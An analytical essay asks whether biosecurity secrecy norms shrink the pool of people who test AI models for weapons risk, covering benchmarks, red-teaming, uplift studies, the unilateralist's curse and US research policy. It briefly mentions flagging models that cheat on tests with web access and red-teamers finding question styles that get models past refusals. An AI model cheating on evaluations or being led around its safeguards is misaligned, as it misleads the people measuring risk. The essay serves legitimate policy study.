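# Information-hazard norms and the supply of people who test AI models for weapons risk

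## What evaluators do and how secrecy could limit their number

AI companies, government institutes and a handful of non-profit groups test AI models to learn whether they could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into computers. A person who designs, runs or grades such tests is a weapons-relevant evaluator, or evaluator for short. The work requires knowledge of the dangerous subject and some understanding of how AI models behave and fail. Biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent the misuse of biology, has strong norms against spreading dangerous knowledge. These norms may well protect the public, but they may also limit the number of evaluators, because it is hard to learn work that nobody teaches openly, and harder for people to prove they are good at it. We don't know whether the norms have that effect, and other causes could produce the same shortage.

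### A biologist who writes test questions

SecureBio, a Boston non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, recruits scientists such as virologists to write test questions. In its guide for contributors, it asks for at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research. It wants questions about practical laboratory problems, hard enough that a trained biologist from another field could not answer them by searching the web or reading the literature. It pays per question, accepts as few as one, and adds $200 for each colleague the writer recommends who gets five questions into the final set. Writers may not draft questions with an AI model, partly because the questions could then be used to train the models being tested.

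*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI assembled one such set. Biologists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience wrote step-by-step procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. For each procedure, the writer planted a mistake in one step, described how the experiment would then turn out, and asked what the mistake was. The biologists submitted more than 100 procedures and checked one another's work. OpenAI kept 52 procedures with three questions each, or 156 questions in all. Twelve other PhD biologists then answered one question per procedure, which gave OpenAI a human score to compare with the models' scores.

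Someone also has to grade free-text answers against a rubric, a list of what a correct answer must contain, and the rubric has to be written by someone who knows the procedure. A second AI model can apply the rubric, but people still have to check unusual cases. When OpenAI gave models web access for the tests in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), staff blocked websites that might hold answers, used a classifier to flag cheating, and reviewed every flagged run by hand.

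Many of these questions aim at tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and close contact and that written instructions do not convey. A baker, for example, knows by touch when dough has been kneaded enough. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that multiple-choice tests generally miss the physical part of this knowledge.

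SecureBio does not give open access to the finished question set and reserves the right not to publish it. Contributors may stay anonymous or be named in the acknowledgements, and those who do much more than write questions may become co-authors.

### The main kinds of test

A question set like this is a benchmark, a fixed list of items that testers can reuse on every new model. Its builder needs laboratory experience and a good sense of what is already online. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, distinguishes benchmarks from red-team exercises and controlled studies.

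Red-teaming means playing the attacker to find out what a system would let a real attacker do. The tester talks with the model, follows up on its answers and probes its safeguards. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes a small group of biosecurity experts who do this for AI companies, including the Stanford microbiologist David Relman. A red-teamer has to know what a malicious person would want to ask and be able to recognise a dangerous answer. OpenAI also wants its biological red-teamers to have excellent judgement in handling sensitive information.

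An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes one run by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 people with minimal experience in biology attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four participants with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet, and the study found no significant uplift.

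Nobody can lawfully run such a trial on a real weapon, so researchers use a benign proxy task, a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of culturing low-risk bacteria. The designer of an uplift study needs to know statistics and trial design and be able to run a safe laboratory. The designer must also understand the dangerous task to judge whether the harmless one is a fair substitute.

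In computer security, evaluators can have a model attempt an actual attack on a simulated network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an imitation corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do it. Building such a network requires skill in offensive security, which is finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The skills are the same whether or not the system's owner has given permission. AISI also has its builders write "capture the flag" challenges (CTFs), puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to recover a hidden piece of text.

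*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. A single count of evaluators would hide similar differences, since there could be plenty of biologists able to write good questions but hardly anyone able to run a laboratory trial.

### The claim in four links

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. For example, a neighbour who mentions that the family next door is abroad until Sunday gives out true information that a burglar could use. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Dual-use research of concern is life-science research whose results could be misapplied, with little or no change, to do serious harm. The standard example is Australian research from 2001 on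 controlling mice, which produced a mouse virus that killed vaccinated animals and made people worry about smallpox.

In the claim that follows, "norms" means professional custom and voluntary guidance. Statutes, treaties and security classification are separate causes, even where they limit the spread of the same facts.

1. Norms against spreading hazardous information keep the material that evaluators need out of open courses.
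2. They keep finished work out of public portfolios.
3. They make some scientists unwilling to build tests.
4. What remains is closed apprenticeship, which grows slowly.

Good evidence that secrecy keeps courses from preparing evaluators would come from teachers who cut material because they feared misuse, and from working evaluators who can name things they needed but found in no course. A gap in the syllabus proves little by itself, since universities also leave out subjects that few students want. If evaluators learned everything they needed in ordinary graduate laboratories, that would count against the link. SecureBio's entry requirement for question writers is some evidence of this, since it includes a year of laboratory experience but nothing about weapons. For red-teaming, however, OpenAI looks for experience in areas such as threat modelling and misuse analysis, which an ordinary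 biology degree is unlikely to include.

A public portfolio is work that a candidate can show to any employer as proof of skill, such as an architect's photographs of finished houses. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asks applicants for one offensive-security post to show a record of output, which may consist of software tools, disclosed vulnerabilities, CTF results or publications. A biologist who has spent a year on unpublished test questions has little to show. Universities also seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers withhold, as Lewis and colleagues observe. Evidence for the second link would be cases in which employers passed over capable candidates because they could not see their work, and the people who built it had withheld it because it was hazardous.

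SecureBio has two reasons to keep its questions private, the simpler being that a model that has seen them in training will pass the test. Ho and Berg looked at the biological tests of eight AI companies and found most of the non-public ones opaque. They accept that information hazards explain part of this, but the companies also left out details that look harmless, such as who did the red-teaming. Outsiders can't tell from the missing details whether a company is being careful or hiding something. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* does explain its caution: it publishes only after domain experts have reviewed the material, and gives information hazards as the reason. The norm does not always remove much. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, was published with one prompt left out, so the people who worked on it have public work to show.

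Unwillingness is harder to observe, because people who decline an invitation rarely publish their reasons. Measuring it would require finding scientists who refused to build tests and cited the hazard, and comparing them with those who refused because they lacked time or money or because an employer forbade it. SecureBio's guide discusses employers' limits on paid outside work at some length, so that obstacle is evidently common enough to plan for. The norm also doesn't influence everyone equally. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by a careers charity, one biosecurity expert favoured sharing more widely and another would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary. Concern about hazards may even make some scientists more willing to build tests, since those who worry about misuse have more reason than most to want models tested.

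Closed apprenticeship is training inside an organisation, under an experienced person, on material that outsiders may not see. It adds people slowly because each newcomer takes up an experienced person's time. If the fourth link holds, most evaluators will have learned under another evaluator, and organisations with money to hire will still be waiting for senior staff to train people. Evidence that outsiders become useful within weeks would count against it. SecureBio's *Plant Biology / Pathology Methods Consultants (part-time)* advertises remote work grading AI assistants, at an average of $80 to $150 an hour, and is aimed especially at graduate students and postdocs. This work is open to outsiders, but grading answers about plant laboratories may be rather different from designing a test of weapons risk.

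Individual careers can be ambiguous evidence for the claim. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she earned a doctorate in cancer research, went into federal policy, moved to biosecurity when the pandemic came, and later built up the US government's capacity to evaluate AI models. She came from open science, which is evidence against the claim, but she seems to have learned evaluation inside government, which roughly fits it.

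The links can also fail separately. If people can learn enough in ordinary laboratories and from published tests, apprenticeship need not be closed, and the fourth link becomes much weaker even if a few scientists still refuse.

### Other causes of a shortage

The most serious alternative to secrecy as an explanation for the shortage is that few people have the necessary combination of skills. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) says that good test builders combine deep expertise, judgement that is hard to write down, familiarity with how AI models fail, and skill in designing tests. It argues that this combination is rare because of how expertise develops, and that ten thousand weaker evaluators cannot replace a hundred excellent ones. If so, good evaluators should also be scarce in open fields such as accountancy, which have no information hazard. Secrecy can then explain only how much worse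 the shortage is in weapons testing than in those fields.

Working in teams reduces the problem because not every member has to know everything. AISI describes its chemistry and biology team as about 20 people, including machine-learning engineers, biologists, chemists and government experts. At SecureBio, the person in the *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity* role runs the tests and passes doubtful scores to specialists.

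Pay is another possible cause of a shortage of evaluators. Anthropic offered $245,000 to $285,000 for a *Biological Safety Research Scientist*, while the Effective Altruism job board, in a machine-written summary, lists an AISI post at £65,000 to £145,000. A gap like that can leave a government team without staff, but it doesn't reduce the total number of evaluators if the people who leave go on testing models at a company. Pay can explain a general shortage only if it draws people out of evaluation and into other work, such as drug development or building the models.

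Laws and security clearance requirements exclude some people regardless of professional norms. Bengio and colleagues note that an uplift study, or its publication, could violate national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and that much relevant data is classified. When AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, it restricted a post leading research on biology and chemistry models to UK nationals and required Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance.

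Lack of funding may also limit the number of evaluators, and a new UK lab offers a rough test of this. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the number of capable evaluators rises quickly once the money arrives, lack of funds was probably the main constraint. If vacancies stay open, there is another cause, perhaps secrecy or the rarity of double expertise.

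### Why biology and computer security need separate verdicts

Biosecurity and computer security treat dangerous knowledge differently. Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2023) in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, attributes this to what happens after someone finds a weakness. Software has a vendor who can repair the product, so researchers may keep quiet for, say, 90 days and then publish everything, partly to teach others how to find similar flaws. Biology has no vendor, and a fix can take years. But Schneier (2012), in *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, drew on computer security's experience to argue that leaving out technical details protects poorly. Kaufman also complicates the claim that secrecy could limit the number of evaluators. The caution he describes belongs to a particular biosecurity community, and an older culture within biology is even more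 open than computer security. A virologist may therefore train for years without encountering the norm.

Testing also differs between cybersecurity and biology. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the Irish Times, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that a jump in cyber capability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Guerra said in the same article that nobody can test biology from end to end, because nobody can let a participant build the weapon.

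So the first two links should be weak in computer security, and the hiring advertisements fit this. AISI's example backgrounds for a *Cybersecurity Engineer* were a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems with permission) with a year's experience, a content engineer at a training platform, and a researcher who hunts for vulnerabilities or collects bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reported flaws). The Alan Turing Institute accepts certificates or practical experience in place of a degree. If evaluators turn out to be just as scarce in computer security, relative to demand, secrecy is probably not the main cause of their scarcity in biology. This comparison is rough, because a teenager can practise breaking into a simulated network at home, while virology needs a laboratory.

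## The theory of when hazardous knowledge should stay closed

Secrecy may be worthwhile even if it makes evaluators scarce. The case for it is strong and comes mostly from a few papers by philosophers and biosecurity researchers.

### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes about thirty ways that true information can do harm. Most have nothing to do with weapons, but those that matter for teaching and testing include data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific facts, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that lets a well-prepared person work out the details. Sometimes that person only needs to learn that something is possible.

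An attention hazard arises when someone points to facts that are already public. An attacker must search through many possible ways to do harm, and a warning about the most potent ones shortens the search. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), written for newcomers to the field, cites a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple such weapons were to produce.

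An evaluator's working materials can pose any of these hazards. The answer key to a biology benchmark can be a data hazard, and a syllabus on testing for weapons risk can be an attention hazard because it has to list what is worth testing.

Bostrom also describes a signaling hazard, which could reduce the number of evaluators even if nothing were kept secret. Able researchers may fear for their reputations and avoid a subject that attracts cranks. If biologists avoid testing AI models for weapons risk for this reason, publishing more of the material might not persuade them to take part.

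Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, and he thinks the best response in many cases is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. Lewis and colleagues suggest judging a particular piece of information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. If a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the most hazardous piece is the one hardest to discover, which may be tacit knowledge of a technique. Information is also more dangerous if it can make up for something else the attacker lacks.

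The risk of publishing also depends on who the attackers are. Publishing easy things adds little risk if the attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know those things already or would soon find them out. But it could help a large number of unskilled attackers, who might otherwise never get past an obstacle that an expert would consider trivial.

Together, these points make a good case against an open biology course for evaluators. The course would select the biology most relevant to weapons, have experts check it, and teach some of the practical skill that beginners lack. A state weapons programme would learn little from it, but a lone amateur might learn the one thing he was missing. Nobody could be sure of this in advance, and Lewis and colleagues treat such uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating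 it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A hazardous fact will probably get out if enough people know it and each of them decides alone whether to publish, even if they are all careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each person estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but whether the fact gets out depends on the person who is most optimistic about publishing it.

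If each of n people has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one person keeps quiet, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n people do. If 25 people each have a 4% chance of wrongly publishing, the chance that all keep quiet is 0.96^25, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that someone publishes. With 50 people, that chance rises to 87%. Publication is likely in both groups even though nobody in them is reckless.

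The formula holds only if people make their mistakes independently. If all 25 trained under the same supervisor and share her blind spots, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a leak falls towards 4%. A small field in which everybody learned from the same few people may therefore be less exposed to the curse than the formula predicts, though its members are also worse at noticing their mistakes.

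Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so. They can share their reasoning, vote, or each set a higher bar for acting. In one version of the model, a typical error in estimating the net benefit is 1, and someone who is one of four people able to publish should do so only if he estimates the net benefit at more than 1. If he were the only one able to publish, any estimate above zero would be enough.

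But the curse also works in reverse. When any one member of a group can block a project, good projects fail too often, and Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem. If a worthwhile course on testing needs the consent of five people, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the same formula gives a 41% chance that the course never runs. So the theory supports caution where a single person can publish, and weaker vetoes where a single reviewer can stop publication. Company and university staff may well face the second situation more often.

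Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not support their principle, since progress has often come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this point, arguing that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, such as loyalty to friends and fear of punishment. It accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but argues that the harms are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor there.

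The horsepox controversy is a reason to doubt that last part. Researchers, partly with a vaccine in mind, built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published the work. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred does what the rest would leave alone. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. Gronvall was also one of Lewis's co-authors on the information-hazards paper, so even people who share a framework can differ about how much harm a single publication adds.

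### What ten years of delay is worth

Secrecy usually delays the spread of hazardous knowledge rather than preventing it. Bakerlee and Alexanian try to quantify the benefit of this delay with an example they call contrived but illustrative. In it, a new design for a biological weapon accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody mentions the design, someone will rediscover it in exactly ten years and everyone will then know, so the world is exposed to it for 20 of the 30 years. If someone publishes it today, the exposure lasts all 30 years, which is 50% longer. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to exposure, the risk from the design also rises by half, from 5% to 7.5% of the original total.

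They conclude that publishing the design today could raise the overall chance of a catastrophe in those 30 years by 2.5 percentage points. But the 5% was a share of the total risk, so the increase should be 2.5% of that total. If the chance of a catastrophe over 30 years is 10%, publication raises it to 10.25%, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point.

The corrected figure of a quarter of a percentage point is still alarming, because it means a 1-in-400 chance of a global catastrophe. But it depends heavily on the assumption that rediscovery would have taken ten years. If someone would have rediscovered the design in two years, publication would lengthen the exposure from 28 years to 30, and the increase would be less than 0.4% of the total risk.

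Keeping a dangerous idea secret achieves very little if researchers at several laboratories are about to have it. But Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that some ideas arrive remarkably late. Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, and people could perhaps have invented the bicycle well before anyone did. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which others were close to the same idea. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments.

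The example also includes only the harm from extra years of exposure, although defenders would have the design ten years earlier too. Bakerlee and Alexanian answer that knowing about a specific threat often wouldn't change what defenders do, because the best measures, such as cleaner indoor air, good protective equipment and vaccines that can be quickly redesigned, work against many threats at once.

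That is a reasonable answer for someone choosing between defences. It is much weaker for an evaluator, who has to recognise a dangerous answer from a model, because a general commitment to clean air doesn't help with that. But evaluators seldom need a new weapon design. Bakerlee and Alexanian treat red-teaming of AI models as a separate case, partly because it has focused on whether models make known routes easier. They found the published work up to March 2024 fairly responsible.

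### What secrecy costs

The best-documented drawback of secrecy is that it lets errors persist. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that seemed to resist existing antitoxins. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. According to Lewis and colleagues, this also severely restricted the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings about how unusual the sequence was and about the resistance to antitoxins that had justified withholding it.

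A hidden benchmark could go wrong in the same way. If the answer key contains an error and only the people who wrote the key can see it, a company may mark a model's correct answer as wrong and conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

In a forum post called *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish list further harms of secrecy. Defences come late when the people who could build them don't know about the threat. Dangerous work may also continue because nobody outside hears of it. In the early 1970s a graduate student mentioned to other scientists that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells. The laboratory fully thought through the dangers only after one of those scientists objected to her supervisor.

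Among the harms of secrecy, the harm to newcomers is the most relevant to evaluators. Crawford and colleagues argue that people early in their careers have more trouble finding information, money and mentors in a secretive field, and that some of them go elsewhere. They add that people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good by evidence and calculation, sometimes end a conversation by calling something an information hazard, even when the facts are already public. Newcomers have to defer, because the reasons for calling it a hazard might be hazardous to share too.

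Their evidence for lost talent is rather weak, however. One example is a hypothetical graduate who sees nobody discussing the biggest risks and concludes that nobody cares. In the real example, laboratories gave up research on dangerous pathogens because regulation made it expensive, which is an effect of law, not of professional norms.

In a reply to the post, a commenter who appears to be Gregory Lewis disputes this diagnosis, writing that information hazards are often, perhaps usually, not the main reason for discretion in biosecurity. He adds that the field is mature, many experts have decades of experience, and subjects that are safe to discuss can still be politically delicate. Newcomers, he says, need credentials and a network before anyone listens to them. If he is right, relaxing the norm would let in fewer people than Crawford and colleagues hope.

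Bakerlee and Alexanian, who defend the norm, agree that caution makes it harder for new people to figure out what is going on, and they call this "awful". They accept it because they expect even the best possible balance to be frustrating.

### Comparing the two sides

An open course for evaluators is worth having if it prevents more misuse than it causes. Let n be the number of people who would try to misuse the course, and u the amount by which it raises each one's chance of carrying out an attack. Let e be the number of capable evaluators who would not exist without the course, and r the amount by which each of them lowers the chance of an attack. Leaving aside other benefits, such as better vaccines, opening the course reduces the risk if

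e × r > n × u

If both sides of the comparison concern the same kind of attack, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the result, because the harm multiplies both sides and cancels out. The fact that a pandemic could kill millions is therefore not enough to justify keeping the knowledge closed, since a missed test could lead to those deaths as well as a leaked lesson could.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten people would misuse the course and that it would raise each one's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. The right-hand side is then 1 in 10,000. If the course produced 50 evaluators, each would have to lower the chance of an attack by more than 2 in a million. Nobody seems to have measured any of the four terms, and although 2 in a million sounds achievable, many other numbers would too.

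Uplift studies such as Active Site's come closest to measuring u, but they measure the help that a model gives. A similar trial, using harmless tasks, could estimate what a course adds. Surveys can't reveal n, because people who plan attacks don't answer them honestly. Researchers should be able to estimate e by comparing open and closed training. Estimating r is much harder, because they would have to trace a test result through a company's decision to an attack that never happened. They could start by counting the releases that companies delayed or changed after a test.

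The rival explanations for the shortage also matter here. If people stay out of evaluation because of low pay, an open course produces hardly any additional evaluators, so e is close to zero and even a small hazard outweighs the benefit.

A teacher who withholds a lesson can still release it next year, but can't take it back once it is published. This argument for staying closed doesn't depend on numbers this uncertain, and I think it is the best reason for keeping the most specific material closed. It is weaker for testing as a whole, because the consequences of testing late can also be irreversible. If a developer releases a dangerous model for anyone to download before evaluators have found the problem, nobody can recall the copies.

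Lewis and colleagues favour options between open access and none, such as checking who has access to particular information. A course that vetted its students might produce most of the evaluators an open course would, while reaching very few attackers. Bakerlee and Alexanian are less hopeful, because vetting people is difficult. They cite two men who had passed their employers' checks: Aldrich Ames, who gave CIA secrets to Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

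### Why the answer may differ for software

Bakerlee and Alexanian write that people can usually patch a computer vulnerability with some effort, while patching a specific biological one will often be vastly harder. The difference affects u because a disclosed flaw helps attackers only until someone fixes it. A flaw fixed within the 90 days that Jeff Kaufman describes as customary in computer security would be exposed for about a fortieth as long as a biological weakness that took ten years to fix. Disclosure also gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

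The contrast is less sharp for teaching than for disclosure. A course in offensive security teaches students how to find flaws in general, a skill they keep after any particular flaw is patched. Owners also leave old systems without updates, so attackers may be able to use a flaw for years after a fix exists. Bakerlee and Alexanian were writing in 2024, and software will lose some of its advantage if AI models come to find flaws faster than people can repair them.

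Tests of AI models in biology fall between the two. Suppose an evaluator finds that a certain style of question gets a model to explain something it should refuse to explain. The developer can retrain the model or block the question, so the weakness is much like a software flaw, at least while the developer controls every copy. But the biology in the answer stays true after the repair. An evaluator could therefore publish how the test worked and, once the developer had fixed the weakness, what it was, while withholding only the model's answer. Newcomers could then learn from the published work, and the evaluator could show it to employers.

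### Whether AI models have already changed the balance

Under the standard Lewis and colleagues propose, a course is hazardous only to the extent that it adds to what is already widely available. AI models have greatly increased what is available. Some have outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory questions. If an amateur can ask a model such questions, a lecture that answers them adds less than it would have ten years ago, so u is smaller.

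Better models also make testing more valuable. When no model could help an attacker, an evaluator had little to find, so r was small. The changes on both sides of the inequality therefore favour openness.

Bostrom thinks that discussing an idea can do harm even when the idea is already public, because discussion makes it more salient. He calls this an attention hazard. A model answers the questions a user thinks to ask, and an amateur may not know what to ask, whereas a course supplies the questions in a sensible order.

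A published course also tells students which answers are right. A model may give a good answer and a bad one in the same confident tone, and an amateur would have to spend time and money in a laboratory to find out which was which. An expert who collects the answers, removes the wrong ones and publishes the rest under a university's name has done much of that work for the amateur. If checking answers is the hardest step for an amateur, then checked answers are the most hazardous thing a teacher can provide. The course would also answer dangerous questions that many models refuse.

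This reply applies fully to a benchmark's answer key, which is a collection of expert-checked facts, but hardly at all to lessons on how to write a clear question, grade consistently or design a fair trial. An experiment could test the cases in between by giving two groups of novices the same AI model and the same harmless laboratory task, but giving only one group the course. If both groups did equally well, the model would already have supplied whatever the course could add for that task.

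## What written rules and guidance forbid in biology

No US research policy stops a biologist from writing test questions for an AI model. The official rules concern experiments on organisms, and most bind only people and institutions that receive government funding. Voluntary guidance is more relevant to evaluators' work, and some of it discourages newcomers from practising what red-teamers do. The law also matters, mainly for people who test nuclear knowledge, share closed material with foreign colleagues, or want to run an uplift study more realistic than a harmless substitute allows.

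### How the official rules came to be about experiments

In 2004 a committee of American scientists under the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone ran them or published the results, such as those that make a pathogen spread more easily or a vaccine ineffective. The committee relied mostly on scientists to police themselves. Its work led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government.

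The board's hardest case came in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and the United States independently engineered mutant forms of H5N1 bird flu. It first recommended that the journals leave out the methods. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, and the journals published them that year with their methods. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) cites a complaint that the board has not offered scientists help with difficult cases since the dispute, although providing it on request was part of the board's original job.

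The government issued a dual-use policy for its own funding agencies in March 2012, and one for universities and other research institutions in September 2014. In May 2024 it replaced both with a single policy that also covered pathogens with pandemic potential. Under the first category of the 2024 policy, a study needed review only if it involved a listed agent or toxin, was reasonably likely to produce one of seven outcomes (such as greater transmissibility), and had a result open to serious misuse with little or no change. A set of written questions doesn't involve handling an agent or changing an organism, so it doesn't meet the first two conditions.

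The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on publishing computational biology in April 2025. They wrote in their description of the workshop that the dual-use policies typically focus on physical laboratory work and give little help in judging computational studies. But they also noted that computational research may fall within the policies' categories. If a biologist asked her university in 2024 whether the policies covered a benchmark, it could therefore have answered yes or no.

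Even in laboratories, the rules affected few studies. Under a 2017 policy, the government set up a panel to review work on enhanced pathogens. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). Atanda and colleagues report that the advisory board acknowledged the policies covered a small fraction of the relevant work. Rules that applied to so few virologists seem unlikely to have directly kept many people out of AI testing.

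### The policy of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The order also called for replacing the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent. Federal money may not pay for an experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, much the same seven as before, if the experiment could also seriously harm society. An independent body first reviews any experiment that might produce such an outcome.

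These restrictions apply only to "research with a biological agent", which doesn't include writing and grading test questions. The policy also exempts purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agents, until someone proposes to make the design. An evaluator with federal money could therefore ask a model to propose a change to a pathogen, but could not build the changed pathogen to check the answer without review, and perhaps not at all. An uplift trial on harmless organisms is allowed, but the lead researcher would have to attest in writing that it had no real chance of producing one of the seven outcomes.

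The exemption also does not apply if the work involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country that the US government has listed. A benchmark developed jointly with such an institution could lose its federal funding even if it involved no laboratory work.

The phrase "information hazard" appears in the policy as one of the ways research can harm society. To meet the policy's definition, research must also involve a biological agent and one of the seven outcomes, so a question set that is hazardous only as information does not qualify.

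Under a less noticed clause that comes closer to covering evaluators' work, research institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security" or the security of life-science research. The policy doesn't explain which information this covers, and a cautious university lawyer could apply the clause to an answer key. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, lists safeguarding knowledge about high-risk experiments among the policy's aims, but adds that the policy isn't meant to impede researchers from conducting or publishing research. Agencies have to issue guidance that might clarify what the clause covers. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180.

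Companies that pay for their own tests are mostly outside these rules. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the government would need further legislation to stop privately funded dangerous experiments. But the policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and under the policy, failing to do so may count against them when they seek federal funding or contracts.

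The policy could still worsen a shortage of evaluators by competing for the same people. Every institution that takes federal life-science money must set up a review committee with at least five members who know the life sciences well enough to judge risky research. The national review body needs specialists in microbiology, biosecurity and cybersecurity, among other fields. Committee service is part-time, so the effect is probably small, and it would come from regulation, not from secrecy.

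More rules for AI may follow. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor work involving both biology and AI. The virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey have proposed in *Nature* that dual-use policies should reflect the risks from AI, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. For now, the emphasis is still on laboratory work. The NIH (2026), the main US funder of medical research, published a draft biosafety policy in August that would cover research on biohazards "in laboratory settings".

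### What a newcomer may practise

BlueDot Impact runs a course on pandemics for people new to biosecurity. Will Saunter adapted the guidance by Bakerlee and Alexanian for the course in May 2024. The first of its six recommendations is to avoid brainstorming novel ways to cause harm with biology, "e.g., via red-teaming". The others are to take examples of threats from well-known history, focus on defences that work against many threats, consult others before acting, kindly steer risky conversations elsewhere, and ask for help.

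The discouraged exercise is close to a red-teamer's daily work of thinking like an attacker. People get better at this by practicing with others who point out what they missed. Participants who follow the guidance won't get that practice on the course, and Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage it even among small groups of trusted people who are careful with information.

The word "novel" leaves more room for red-teaming AI models than this suggests, however, because that work has mostly concerned known routes to harm. The guidance also lists topics that seem safe to discuss, including the organisms that twentieth-century weapons programmes developed, the horsepox and mousepox papers, accidental laboratory releases, and one of the two H5N1 papers from the dispute of 2011 and 2012. It also lists what language models can currently tell people about classic agents such as anthrax, and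 publicly disclosed methods of measuring this.

A participant can therefore learn a lot about testing without breaking any of the recommendations. He can take a published benchmark and work out which questions a web search would answer, whether the scoring is fair, and why two models got different results. To stay within the recommendations, he would have to avoid testing whether a model can come up with ideas for new weapons, because Bakerlee and Alexanian think that information about this ability could itself be hazardous. As models improve, this may become the most important ability to test, but it is also the one with the least open material for newcomers to learn from.

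Several entries on the list separate a general fact from its details. For example, participants may discuss the fact that some companies sell synthetic DNA without screening orders properly, but a list of those companies would be an information hazard. This distinction is sensible for a discussion group but less useful for training an evaluator, who has to grade answers by their details.

Bakerlee and Alexanian encourage participants to check with others, ideally more senior people in biosecurity, before they publish a blog post or launch a hackathon, an event where people build software together over a day or two. Blog posts and hackathon projects are easy ways for someone without a job in the field to show what they can do. Asking first takes little effort if somebody answers, and Bakerlee gives participants a form for reaching him, anonymously if they wish. But a senior person who has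 doubts and no time may find it easiest to advise against the project, which is the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse.

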